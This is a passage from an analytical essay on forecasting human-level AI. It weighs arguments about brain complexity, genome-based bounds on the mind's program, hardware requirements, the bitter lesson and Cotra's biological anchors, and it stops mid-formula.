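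Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990 the job took about an hour. In 2000, on a far faster laptop, he had to leave it running overnight. He attributed this partly to disk capacity growing faster than the speed of the connections that read the disks, and partly to the running time of many algorithms growing faster than the amount of data. A computer whose speed doubles every eighteen months is about 100 times faster after ten years, but if a program's running time rises with the square of its data, the faster computer can handle only ten times as much data in the same time. He also blamed what he called brittleness. A small mismatch can stop a whole program, and large programs accumulate old code that nobody dares to change.

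The laptop example is weaker than it looks, because the newer machine was indexing a much larger disk and could have taken longer even if its software was no worse. Lanier also admitted that he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. By Moravec's account, speech recognition is one of the fields in which programs had begun to learn from examples, whereas most of Lanier's evidence concerns software that people write line by line.

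Lanier wrote that some of his colleagues imagined running a neural network, which can learn, on an ordinary operating system and waiting for Moore's Law to make it large enough to have an insight. He objected that in every known case, the parts of a system that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. This generalisation was reasonable in 2000, but it has not held for neural networks. Training can transform their abilities in months while the operating system stays the same.

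### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves applied the argument to brain science in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). Kurzweil had forecast a "singularity", a point at which machines far surpass human intelligence, for about 2045. Allen and Greaves replied that his timetable required neuroscience to accelerate enormously, but that scientific insights come irregularly, with long periods of slow laboratory work between them. They called the main obstacle the complexity brake: as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need ever more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories.

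AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), set the argument out as premises, which run roughly as follows.

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain in enough detail by 2045, because they have barely begun and the complexity brake slows them down.
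4. They are unlikely to duplicate one by then, because even a good scan is not enough without knowledge of how the parts behave.
5. AI researchers are unlikely to create an equivalent from scratch by then, because they are far from it, their progress is not exponential, and the same brake applies to them.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. To illustrate the fourth premise, Allen and Greaves wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes the passage.

 

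AI Impacts found the third and fifth premises the most doubtful, because Allen and Greaves offered no measure of how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go. Rising difficulty does not by itself determine a date. If each discovery takes twice as much work as the one before and effort stays constant, the tenth takes 512 times as long as the first. But if effort also doubles at regular intervals, because there are more scientists with better instruments, discoveries arrive at a steady rate. The date then depends on how many discoveries remain, which Allen and Greaves did not estimate.

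Kurzweil replied in *Technology Review* the same month. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, quotes both sides at length and shows how little they agreed on. Allen and Greaves had written that advanced software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Kurzweil answered that technological progress is like a gas, which behaves very regularly as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of a single particle. But the regular trends he had in mind were in the price and capacity of computers, and Allen and Greaves doubted that understanding follows the same curve.

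Kurzweil's better argument was that the brain must repeat itself on a huge scale, with about a billion pattern recognisers in the cortex and billions of repeated patterns of neurons in the cerebellum. If every circuit had its own design, he reasoned, the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, and the genome has room for only tens of millions. The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this inference from the genome to the brain's design the year before. Kurzweil also said that reverse engineering would give AI researchers methods they could borrow without copying every detail, and denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it.

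Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* quotes an objection to the picture of repetition, that brains consist of hundreds of distinct cell types with elaborate wiring rules, not billions of identical LEGO blocks. Both descriptions could be right. Suppose there are 500 cell types and every ordered pair of types needs its own wiring rule of 100 bits. That makes 250,000 rules and 25 million bits, or about 3 megabytes, which fits easily within Kurzweil's limit. But neuroscientists would still have to discover all 250,000 rules, which could take a very long time even though the design is compact.

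### Worms and flies on a computer

Small animals can be used to test this view, because computers have long been powerful enough to simulate their nervous systems. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron requires up to 4 million FLOP/s. At that rate, the worm's neurons would need about 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, or roughly one cent's worth of AI chips at late-2025 prices. If hardware were the main obstacle, somebody should have simulated the worm completely long ago.

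Researchers published the wiring of the roundworm C. elegans in 1986, after fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand through printed micrographs. Their map combines data from several worms and shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces all of the worm's behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the simulated neurons to the body but not back, and the simulated worm cannot follow a chemical trail, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn, as a real one does. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, connects brain, body and surroundings in a loop, and reproduces simple sensory responses and a realistic zigzag movement.

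Much of the gap is a lack of measurements. Experimenters have recorded the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, so OpenWorm's builders had to infer the rest from other species. Nobody has recorded 90 per cent of the worm's neurons at once. One of the larger studies followed about 150 neurons in the head, less than twice a second. The wiring diagram also omits some of the signalling between neurons. In 2023 Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons by stimulating one neuron and watching the others, and the signals often did not go where the diagram predicted. Some neurons communicate by releasing chemicals that spread outside the synapses, including more than 300 small signalling proteins.

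Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling the worms' biology. The best network could predict neural activity up to about twenty seconds ahead. But the networks have no senses or body, so researchers cannot use them to test whether the predictions are good enough to produce a worm's behaviour.

The failure to emulate the worm on a computer is evidence that ample hardware does not by itself produce the software, but it doesn't show how hard the problem is, because so few people have worked on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A larger effort might have filled many of the gaps years ago.

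Researchers have gone further with the fruit fly, which has a much bigger brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu (also a co-author of the emulation report) and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from a complete map of an adult fly's brain. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing at a threshold, and its predicted chemical transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted other neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to start feeding. They tested further predictions by activating neurons in live flies. The model also identified a circuit for grooming the antennae.

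Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from a map of the fly's wiring, left the unknown properties of the cells open, and trained the network to detect motion in video. The trained model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Training could estimate the unknown properties because the researchers knew the wiring and had a good idea of what the circuit was for.

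In 2025 Berg and colleagues mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, which gives modellers the path from the senses to the muscles. The existing models still cover one sense and a few reflexes, such as feeding and grooming, which are a small part of what a fly does. Most leave out learning and the slower chemical signals. Even so, the fly's wiring alone, with crude model neurons, was enough to predict some of its behaviour, which counts against the idea that researchers must measure everything before a model is useful.

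### A chip that neuroscientists could not explain

More measurements would help with the worm, but they might never add up to an understanding of it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examined this problem by studying the 1970s processor in the Atari games console as if it were a brain. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections of all its 3,510 switching transistors, and a simulation gave the state of every transistor and wire at every moment. No neuroscientist has data nearly as good on a brain. The chip's "behaviours" were starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

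Jonas and Kording first disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, disabling any one of 1,565 made no difference, and disabling any one of 186 stopped exactly one game. Those 186 do small general jobs, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter for one game, but a careless experimenter might conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong. Next, Jonas and Kording looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the last point on the screen. Some responded strongly, but none of the five they displayed directly helped set the brightness. Averaging activity over regions of the chip gave rhythms that looked like brain waves but revealed almost nothing about the computation.

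Some methods did better. A statistical summary of all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. A test of which regions predict activity in others found some true connections, but missed the effect of one part of the chip, the accumulator, on the registers. None of the analyses recovered anything like the account an engineering student learns of how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

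Jonas and Kording themselves raise the objection that a chip is not a brain, but most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. Engineers designed it, it has far fewer parts, and its transistors have far fewer connections than neurons do. However, Jonas and Kording recorded only the start of each game, and they could not give the chip simple test programs that would isolate one operation.

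The chip example lacked a theory. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells an older joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik about repairing a radio. An engineer traces the components, draws the circuit diagram and understands the radio. A biologist collects a hundred radios, removes one part from each and notes which ones buzz. The engineer succeeds because he already knows what circuits are for. Unlike the biologist in the joke, worm researchers often know which equations they want to use but lack the numbers to put into them. Better microscopes can supply those numbers, and the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Nobody can chart progress toward a missing theory in the same way, so a forecaster who believes that theory is the bottleneck has little basis for any particular date.

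The experiment is also evidence against this view, because the simulated chip ran the games correctly even though none of the analyses could explain it. The simulation's makers needed the wiring and the behaviour of a single transistor, and they could have copied the chip without knowing what a register was. But the simulation was slow, managing about 1,000 clock cycles a second, while the original chip ran at more than a million. Someone who understood the chip could write a far faster imitation. Understanding the brain may therefore bring human-level AI sooner by reducing the computation it needs, even if that understanding is not strictly necessary.

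### Building without understanding

Allen and Greaves needed the stronger claim that nobody can build a mind without first understanding one. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected this claim within days of their essay, arguing that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. The worm example shows how much a scan can leave out, so for brains Cannon's argument depended mostly on future advances.

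Learning systems are a better answer, because training yields programs that no one wrote. Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that researchers could partly explain image-classifying networks but that more complex networks were still completely opaque, even though people had built them and could inspect every number inside. The builders knew how to train the networks but didn't understand what training had produced. Large language models, which developers trained without a theory of the mind, are now the most important example.

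This weakens the last of Allen and Greaves's five premises the most. They treated creating an equivalent from scratch as another task that depends on scientific insight, and judged its prospects by how slowly insight accumulates. If training can replace much of that insight, the pace of neuroscience is a poor guide to S. Defenders of the view must then argue that training cannot find some part of human ability, and the difficulty of explaining a brain, or a 1970s games console, is not evidence of that. People still have to devise the learning procedure, and how much understanding that takes depends on how simple a working procedure can be.

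## The view that the mind's program is short

Every human brain grows from a single cell, so any design it follows has to fit in that cell. The cell's DNA holds far less information than a description of the finished brain. Some researchers conclude that the starting program for a mind is short, perhaps short enough for a team of people to write. They regard the brain's 100 trillion synapses as the program's output, and so not a reason to think the program is too long to write. If they are right, the software date, S, could come well before neuroscientists have finished explaining the brain.

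Some people who think the mind's program is short also think the right program would run on cheap hardware. That claim needs separate evidence, because a short program can take an enormous amount of computing to run.

### What the genome has room for

DNA is a chain of base pairs, each of which comes in one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to record one. The human genome has about 3 billion of them and can hold at most

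3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or 750 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the genome's capacity with a list of the brain's connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a list that gives the target of every one of 10¹⁴ synapses needs

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 460 terabytes. This is some 600,000 times more than the genome can hold, even if DNA did nothing except describe the brain. The list also leaves out the strength of each synapse, which would add a few bits apiece.

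The genome of a small enough animal can hold a complete table of the connections between its neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point out that the worm *C. elegans* has a genome of about 2 × 10⁸ bits, while a table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which takes only 9 × 10⁴. The genome could hold that table about two thousand times, and the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. The human genome is too small for such a table, so it has to hold rules instead, some for growing the connections and some for changing them with experience.

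Growth rules can be very compact. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size. Longer connections need a more elaborate mechanism, and *Constructive connectomics* proposes one. As cells divide, related cells end up near one another with similar patterns of active genes, which leaves gradients across the tissue that a growing nerve fibre can follow. The mouse embryo therefore doesn't need a plain list of its brain's connections, which would take up roughly 10 terabytes.

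The neuroscientists who wrote *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity* put the argument in terms of description length. Nobody can get an object more complex than the program and data that produce it. If g is the genome, then

K(design of the brain) ≤ |g| + c,

where c is the length of a program that carries out the growth. Biologists dispute how small c is, since an embryo also depends on the machinery of the egg cell and on its surroundings. Chance adds a great deal of detail too, but a programmer can ignore most of it. Identical twins have the same genome and differently wired brains, and both can think.

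Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can produce useful wiring before any learning. They first trained an artificial network with about 600,000 connection strengths to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with 98 per cent accuracy. They then trained a second network, with only about 2,000 adjustable numbers, to represent the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, it calculated how strongly to connect them. A large network wired this way got 94 per cent of the digits right with no further training. When the second network was made smaller still, for a 1,038-fold compression, the large network got 79 per cent right. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a 92-fold compression gave 76 per cent accuracy before training, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network.

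These compressions are far below the factor of 600,000 that the brain would need. The compressed digit network also learned to sort pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than a network that started from random connections, so the rules were specific to digits rather than useful for vision in general. Still, the experiment shows that wiring can be both highly compressible and good at a task, which the genome argument requires.

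Zador himself thinks that evolution has built some skills into animals rather than producing a blank learning machine. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice dig burrows in the style of their own species even when raised by foster mothers of another. Some of the genome's limited space must therefore go to particular skills, whereas Turing had hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism". Engineers can presumably leave out skills such as burrowing, but they may need other built-in knowledge that lets children learn so much from so little experience.

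### Attempts at a tighter figure

Several writers have tried to lower the 750-megabyte limit. In his 2001 reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil put the genome at 800 million bytes and its useful content at 23 million, which he noted was smaller than Microsoft Word. He reached the smaller figure by removing repetition, such as that of Alu, a sequence that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. In 2010 he estimated the compressed genome at 50 million bytes and assigned half of that to the brain, which left 25 million bytes, or "a million lines of code". The one-half share is a guess, and Alu cannot account for most of the compression, because it is about 300 base pairs long and even a million copies would fill only a tenth of the genome.

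Nielsen's estimate in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* starts from the difference between human and chimpanzee DNA, which is roughly 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assumed for the sake of argument that half of these bits affect the brain, which leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. English text carries about one bit per letter, so this is equivalent to 25 million words, or thirty King James Bibles. Nielsen thought that no single person could master that much, but that a group of specialists might. A crude description of every connection in the brain would take half a billion times as many bits.

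However, this figure measures only the changes needed to turn a chimpanzee's brain into a human one, and nobody has the program for a chimpanzee's brain. Nielsen recognized this problem. He guessed that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the part that chimpanzees lack, but he allowed that the human brain might be only a minor upgrade. Zador, by contrast, finds no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle that a mouse's lacks. That would put nearly all the difficulty in the part that humans share with other animals, which Nielsen left out.

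Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate the maximum amount of information natural selection can keep in a genome.

1. If half of each generation dies without reproducing, selection has made one yes-or-no choice, so the population's genes can gain at most one bit per generation.
2. Mammals miscopy about one base pair in 10⁸ each generation.
3. Most mutations that matter are harmful, and each of them eventually costs one death, however mild it is.
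4. Selection at this strength can therefore protect only about 10⁸ base pairs from decay.

At two bits each, 10⁸ base pairs come to 25 megabytes for the whole body, brain included.

Yudkowsky tested the calculation with a small simulation of a sexually reproducing population, and it did not show the limit he expected. He added a note to the essay asking readers not to cite the figure. A summary on LessWrong explains that the calculation failed because sex shuffles mutations together, so some individuals carry many more harmful ones than others, and a single death can remove several at once. If individuals carry N harmful mutations on average, the worse half of the population carries about √N more than the better half. Removing the worse half each generation can then balance √N new errors instead of one. The limit on the number of useful base pairs becomes the inverse square of the error rate,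 or 10¹⁶. This is three million times the size of the human genome, so it does not constrain the genome in practice.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a different objection in the comments. If most of a program's code arises at random and the programmer can correct only K bits of it, far more than K bits of the finished program might do something useful, and there may be no K-bit string from which anyone could reconstruct it. So even a correct count of the bits that selection chose would not determine how long the resulting program is.

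Biologists have argued over the one-bit limit for decades. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a version he derived in 1995, which he says holds with or without sexual reproduction. The physicist David MacKay calculated in 1999 that a sexual population could gain about √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits, or 10,000 bits for a genome of 10⁸ bits. MacKay assumed that each good gene adds a little to fitness independently of the others. Worden objects that the effects of genes do not simply add up, because a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, and an eye or a brain needs many parts to fit together. If he is right, and if the nervous system gained an illustrative tenth of a bit per generation, about 100 million generations of animals with brains would have produced at most 10 million bits of brain design, or 1.25 megabytes.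 The human additions would be at most a few per cent of that, far less than Nielsen's 125 million bits.

A proof published the same year weakens Worden's position. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, showed that the information a population gains in one generation is at most

k × N × C,

where N is the number of individuals, C measures in bits how unequally they reproduce, and k is 2 when selection acts on both parents. The older limits, Worden's included, came from models without chance, and evolution can beat them by up to a factor of N when selection on each gene is weak. With 10,000 individuals and a C of just 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, so a million generations could in principle fill a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, since some selection was probably strong,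 and therefore inefficient, and its direction could have changed over time.

How much information a genome can keep, as opposed to gain, is still an open problem. Watkins compared simple models of sexual and asexual reproduction in *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel*, and a limit close to Yudkowsky's does apply to organisms that never exchange genes. For mammals, the pace of evolution does not yet give a tighter limit than genome size. Comparing DNA sequences directly is more useful, and shows detectable signs of selection in less than 15 per cent of the human genome, although the rest could still hold a fair amount of information spread very thinly.

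The table converts these sizes to lines of code at Kurzweil's rate of 25 bytes a line.

| Estimate | What it covers | Megabytes | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome, uncompressed | Body and brain | 750 | 30 million |
| DNA under detectable selection | Body and brain | up to 113 | 4.5 million |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | Brain | 25 | 1 million |
| Yudkowsky (withdrawn) | Body and brain | 25 | 1 million |
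| Kurzweil, 2001 | Body and brain | 23 | 920,000 |
| Nielsen | Human brain minus chimpanzee brain | 16 | 630,000 |
| Worden | Any animal's brain | 1.25 | 50,000 |

Four of the seven estimates are close to 20 megabytes, but they do not confirm one another because they measure different things, and one rests on a calculation that its inventor abandoned. The safest estimate by far is 750 megabytes. Even that is small, since a program of that size would have 30 million lines, which is within the range that large organisations write and maintain.

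Even the lowest estimate is fifty times the length of the kind of program people often imagine when they talk about a simple secret of intelligence. Nielsen said he did not believe anyone would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines, or a neural network that is really easy to describe, that implements AI. He still recommended working as if one existed, because optimists try things that pessimists don't. Forecasters can't derive a date from this research advice.

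### The same circuit many times over

If the brain's design is short, much of the brain must repeat itself, and the cortex does look repetitive. Neuroscientists have long speculated that it consists of many copies of one "canonical" circuit, and Zador notes that the areas for sight and hearing are wired in much the same way, apart from some local differences.

Experiments on rewired ferrets, whose eyes sent signals to the auditory cortex, tested how far this similarity goes. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) reported the orientation map in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that such animals also developed an orderly map of the retina there. That map has two dimensions, whereas the auditory cortex normally arranges its neurons by pitch, which has only one. If one area of cortex can do another's work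 when its input changes, the genome need not contain a separate learning method for each.

The substitution was imperfect. The rewired neurons responded more weakly than normal visual neurons, and to larger patches of the scene. The map also depended partly on connections that are typical of the auditory pathway, so the ferret's original wiring plan still had an effect. *Against cortical reorganisation*, a critical review, emphasises that genes give each area of cortex its own identity, which electrical activity then adjusts, and that the surgeons operated before these identities were fixed. This seriously limits claims about adult brains, but it matters less here because a newborn's cortex is much closer to the starting program than an adult's. A bigger limitation is that the experiments compared two sensory areas and did not test the parts of the brain that handle language or planning,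 which ferrets barely have.

Nielsen mentions some evidence against the idea of one simple algorithm for everything. Anthropologists and psychologists have found many complex behaviours in every human culture, including music, dance, swear words, pronouns and a taboo on incest between mother and son. Many abilities also depend on particular areas of the brain that are in much the same place in everyone. This suggests a good deal of specialised machinery, but as with Minsky's many mechanisms, the whole program could still be fairly short, so the evidence doesn't refute the genome argument.

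### Programs that would need little hardware

One of Zador's examples of a short rule is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction fits in a sentence, but DeepMind's computers had to play millions of games to carry it out. The brain's design could be similar. It could fit on an old CD-ROM and still need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 10²¹, to run. The size of the genome doesn't show which, so people who think the program would also need little computing power need another argument for that.

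John McCarthy based his argument that the mind's program is short on the weakness of existing programs. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reasoned that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people at a task, its programmers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. Chess programs made up for this lack of understanding by examining millions of positions. This did not work in Go, because a player has to divide the board into smaller contests and then consider how they interact, and nobody knew how to program that.

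The fastest computer of 1977, the Cray-1, performed about 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, six million times less than Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Its main memory held 8 megabytes, too little for the starting program, which Kurzweil put at 25 million bytes, let alone for what an adult has learned. McCarthy gave no competing calculation. Contrary to what his argument suggests, AlphaGo Zero mastered Go through large amounts of training, without anyone first working out how people divide up the board. McCarthy's claim is still hard to refute, because a Go program that needs far less computation may exist, and failing to write one doesn't show that it is impossible.

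Yudkowsky has gone further, claiming that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, a processor from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, knew of no written justification for this and doubted the claim about the 286. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a person knows about the world.

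Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, defended a weaker claim with numbers. He asked what hardware would be needed to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after the method had become widely known. He gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would run it at human speed. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus at the time was that meeting a less demanding standard would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,600 times what the card can do.

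Byrnes treats the brain's own computing as an upper limit and adjusts Carlsmith's mechanistic method downwards. He assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, the lower of Carlsmith's two figures, each receiving at most one pulse per second, which gives at most 10¹⁴ pulses per second. He allows one operation per pulse where Carlsmith allowed up to 100, partly because in one model of cortical neurons the branches do little more than simple logic, such as "fire if all of these inputs are active". The result is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the card.

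Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ very conservative, since engineers who understood the brain's method would not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly or simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, but the simulation takes thousands of times longer. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to make a perfect imitation of it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, while imperfect imitations that played the same games had run well on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. On these grounds, Byrnes would lower the figure by another factor of perhaps 100, though he admits he gives no justification for that number.

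The analogies show that a faithful simulation can waste almost all of its computing, but not how much of a neuron's activity is waste. Simulating a whole brain with the model neurons of Spieler and colleagues, which closely reproduce a simulated cell's output, would take 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 40,000 times Byrnes's limit. Byrnes has to assume that nearly all of that precision is unnecessary for thought, which may be true.

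The other half of Byrnes's case concerns memory. He estimated that an adult's brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That much information would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and at the same speed the card could read through it only ten times a second. Byrnes kept his estimate of 75 per cent because he had already allowed for errors of this size and thinks people use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

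He lists several ways in which he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some important principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with brute force. He also worries about things nobody has thought of, and about his treatment of memory. If the right measure is the number of synapses after all, the program would need 10 to 100 terabytes.

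In the comments on the essay, one critic accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second but denied that a graphics card could perform them. Such cards reach their top speed only on dense tables of numbers, in which every entry takes part in the calculation. The brain's connections are sparse, so a dense table of them would consist mostly of zeros. The critic estimated that it would need at least 10¹⁵ entries, updated 100 times a second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the program instead handled only the connections in use, memory speed would limit the card. At one byte per operation, the program would need 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and a card can fetch only 10¹², so it would take about 100 cards. The critic added that compressing the brain's knowledge into a few gigabytes would not help, because compact circuits generally take more computation to use.

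Byrnes replied that a good program does not need an artificial synapse for each real one. If a single fact is used in a thousand calculations, the brain may need a thousand synapses for it, because its synapses both store and calculate, whereas a computer can keep one copy. A programmer might also replace a column of 100 neurons with a single unit that does the same job. The critic's numbers are sound for a program that copies the brain's circuits, but Byrnes has a different kind of program in mind. Nobody has written that program, so they could not settle the question by measurement.

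The disagreement matters much less for when human-level AI becomes feasible than for who could run it. Chips that deliver the critic's 10¹⁷ FLOP/s cost about $1.1 million at the end of 2025, which a large AI company can easily afford. Governments could track such a program far more easily if it needed a data centre than if it ran on a gaming computer.

Byrnes suspects that training would also take little compute. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. If an artificial learner were equally efficient, one card could train it in twenty years, and 100 cards could do so in about ten weeks if they shared the work perfectly. Extrapolations from language models have put this ratio at several hundred million, and Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference.

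By 2025 Byrnes was arguing that the cortex runs a single, fairly uniform learning method that nobody has yet discovered, and that discovering it would make human-level AI possible on very little hardware. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, but the theories contradict one another, and none has led to a program that does what a cortex does. Critics ask why nobody has found the method already, with so much money at stake. Byrnes concedes that such oversights are rare, but cites wheeled suitcases as a simple idea that people missed for a long time. If he is right, the hardware surplus is already huge, and the date of human-level AI depends on when somebody discovers the method, which chip prices can't help forecasters predict. McCarthy reported in 2007 that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and he concluded that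 nobody could predict when AI would reach human level.

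## The view that computing power buys the software

Some forecasters believe that developers don't need to discover how thinking works, because training with enough computing power will produce the program. The software date, S, is then also a hardware date, because it is when somebody can afford the training compute. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated only the computing power needed to run a mind, which on this view is less than the amount needed to train one.

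### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He reasoned that the available computing hardly changes during a typical research project, so the surest way to improve a program is to add more human knowledge to it. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and a method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one. The hand-built program often can't catch up, because the added knowledge has made it too complicated to benefit much from faster machines.

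Sutton named two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows: search, which examines many possibilities, and learning. A program using massive search beat Kasparov at chess, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical programs beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers used to write detectors for edges and simple solid shapes, but have since replaced them with neural networks that have very few built-in assumptions.

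Sutton picked these four fields, and in all of them a program could get plenty of examples or practice games, with clear feedback on each. The pattern may not hold for work where feedback takes years. People also had to invent the general methods. Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wanted researchers to build in only the methods that can discover such contents. He could therefore accept the genome argument's short starting program and still expect the learned content to be far too large for anyone to write.

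The view is now common among people who study AI trends. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", with algorithms and data as other important factors. But forecasters need an estimate of how much computing would be enough for human-level AI, and Sutton did not give one.

### Six guesses at the price

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) how many FLOP it would take to train a "transformative" AI with the methods of 2020. She defined transformative AI as AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. That is not quite the same as human-level AI, but she expected such a system to need to learn new work about as efficiently as a person does. Since nobody had trained one, she used six quantities from biology, which she called anchors, as possible guides to the amount.

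The **lifetime anchor** is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Cotra allowed 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and took Carlsmith's best guess for the brain:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

This was only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra thought machines would need much more than a child does. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on ten thousand lifetimes of play, and neither was close to transformative. Babies may also be born with useful evolved expectations, for instance about faces and solid objects. She multiplied the figure by a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily", which gives 10²⁷. She then ruled out amounts that companies had already tried and gave less weight to those they could easily have afforded,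 since a company would probably have trained such a system if it were that cheap. This raised the median to 10²⁸.

For the **evolution anchor**, Cotra added up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, at 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds this comes to

10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

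She regarded this as close to an upper limit, with a 10 per cent chance that the true requirement is higher. Engineers can use smaller populations than nature did and can test directly for the abilities they want. AlphaStar's whole training run was equivalent to less than a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. However, the estimate covers only the animals' brains, and anyone who repeated the process on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings.

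Cotra put most weight on three **neural network anchors**. These start from the size of the brain and use the behaviour of existing networks to work out the cost of training something that size. She assumed a system that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain. From the usual ratio of computation to parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), she inferred about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is near the number of synapses. The cost of training is then

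training FLOP = F × H × N,

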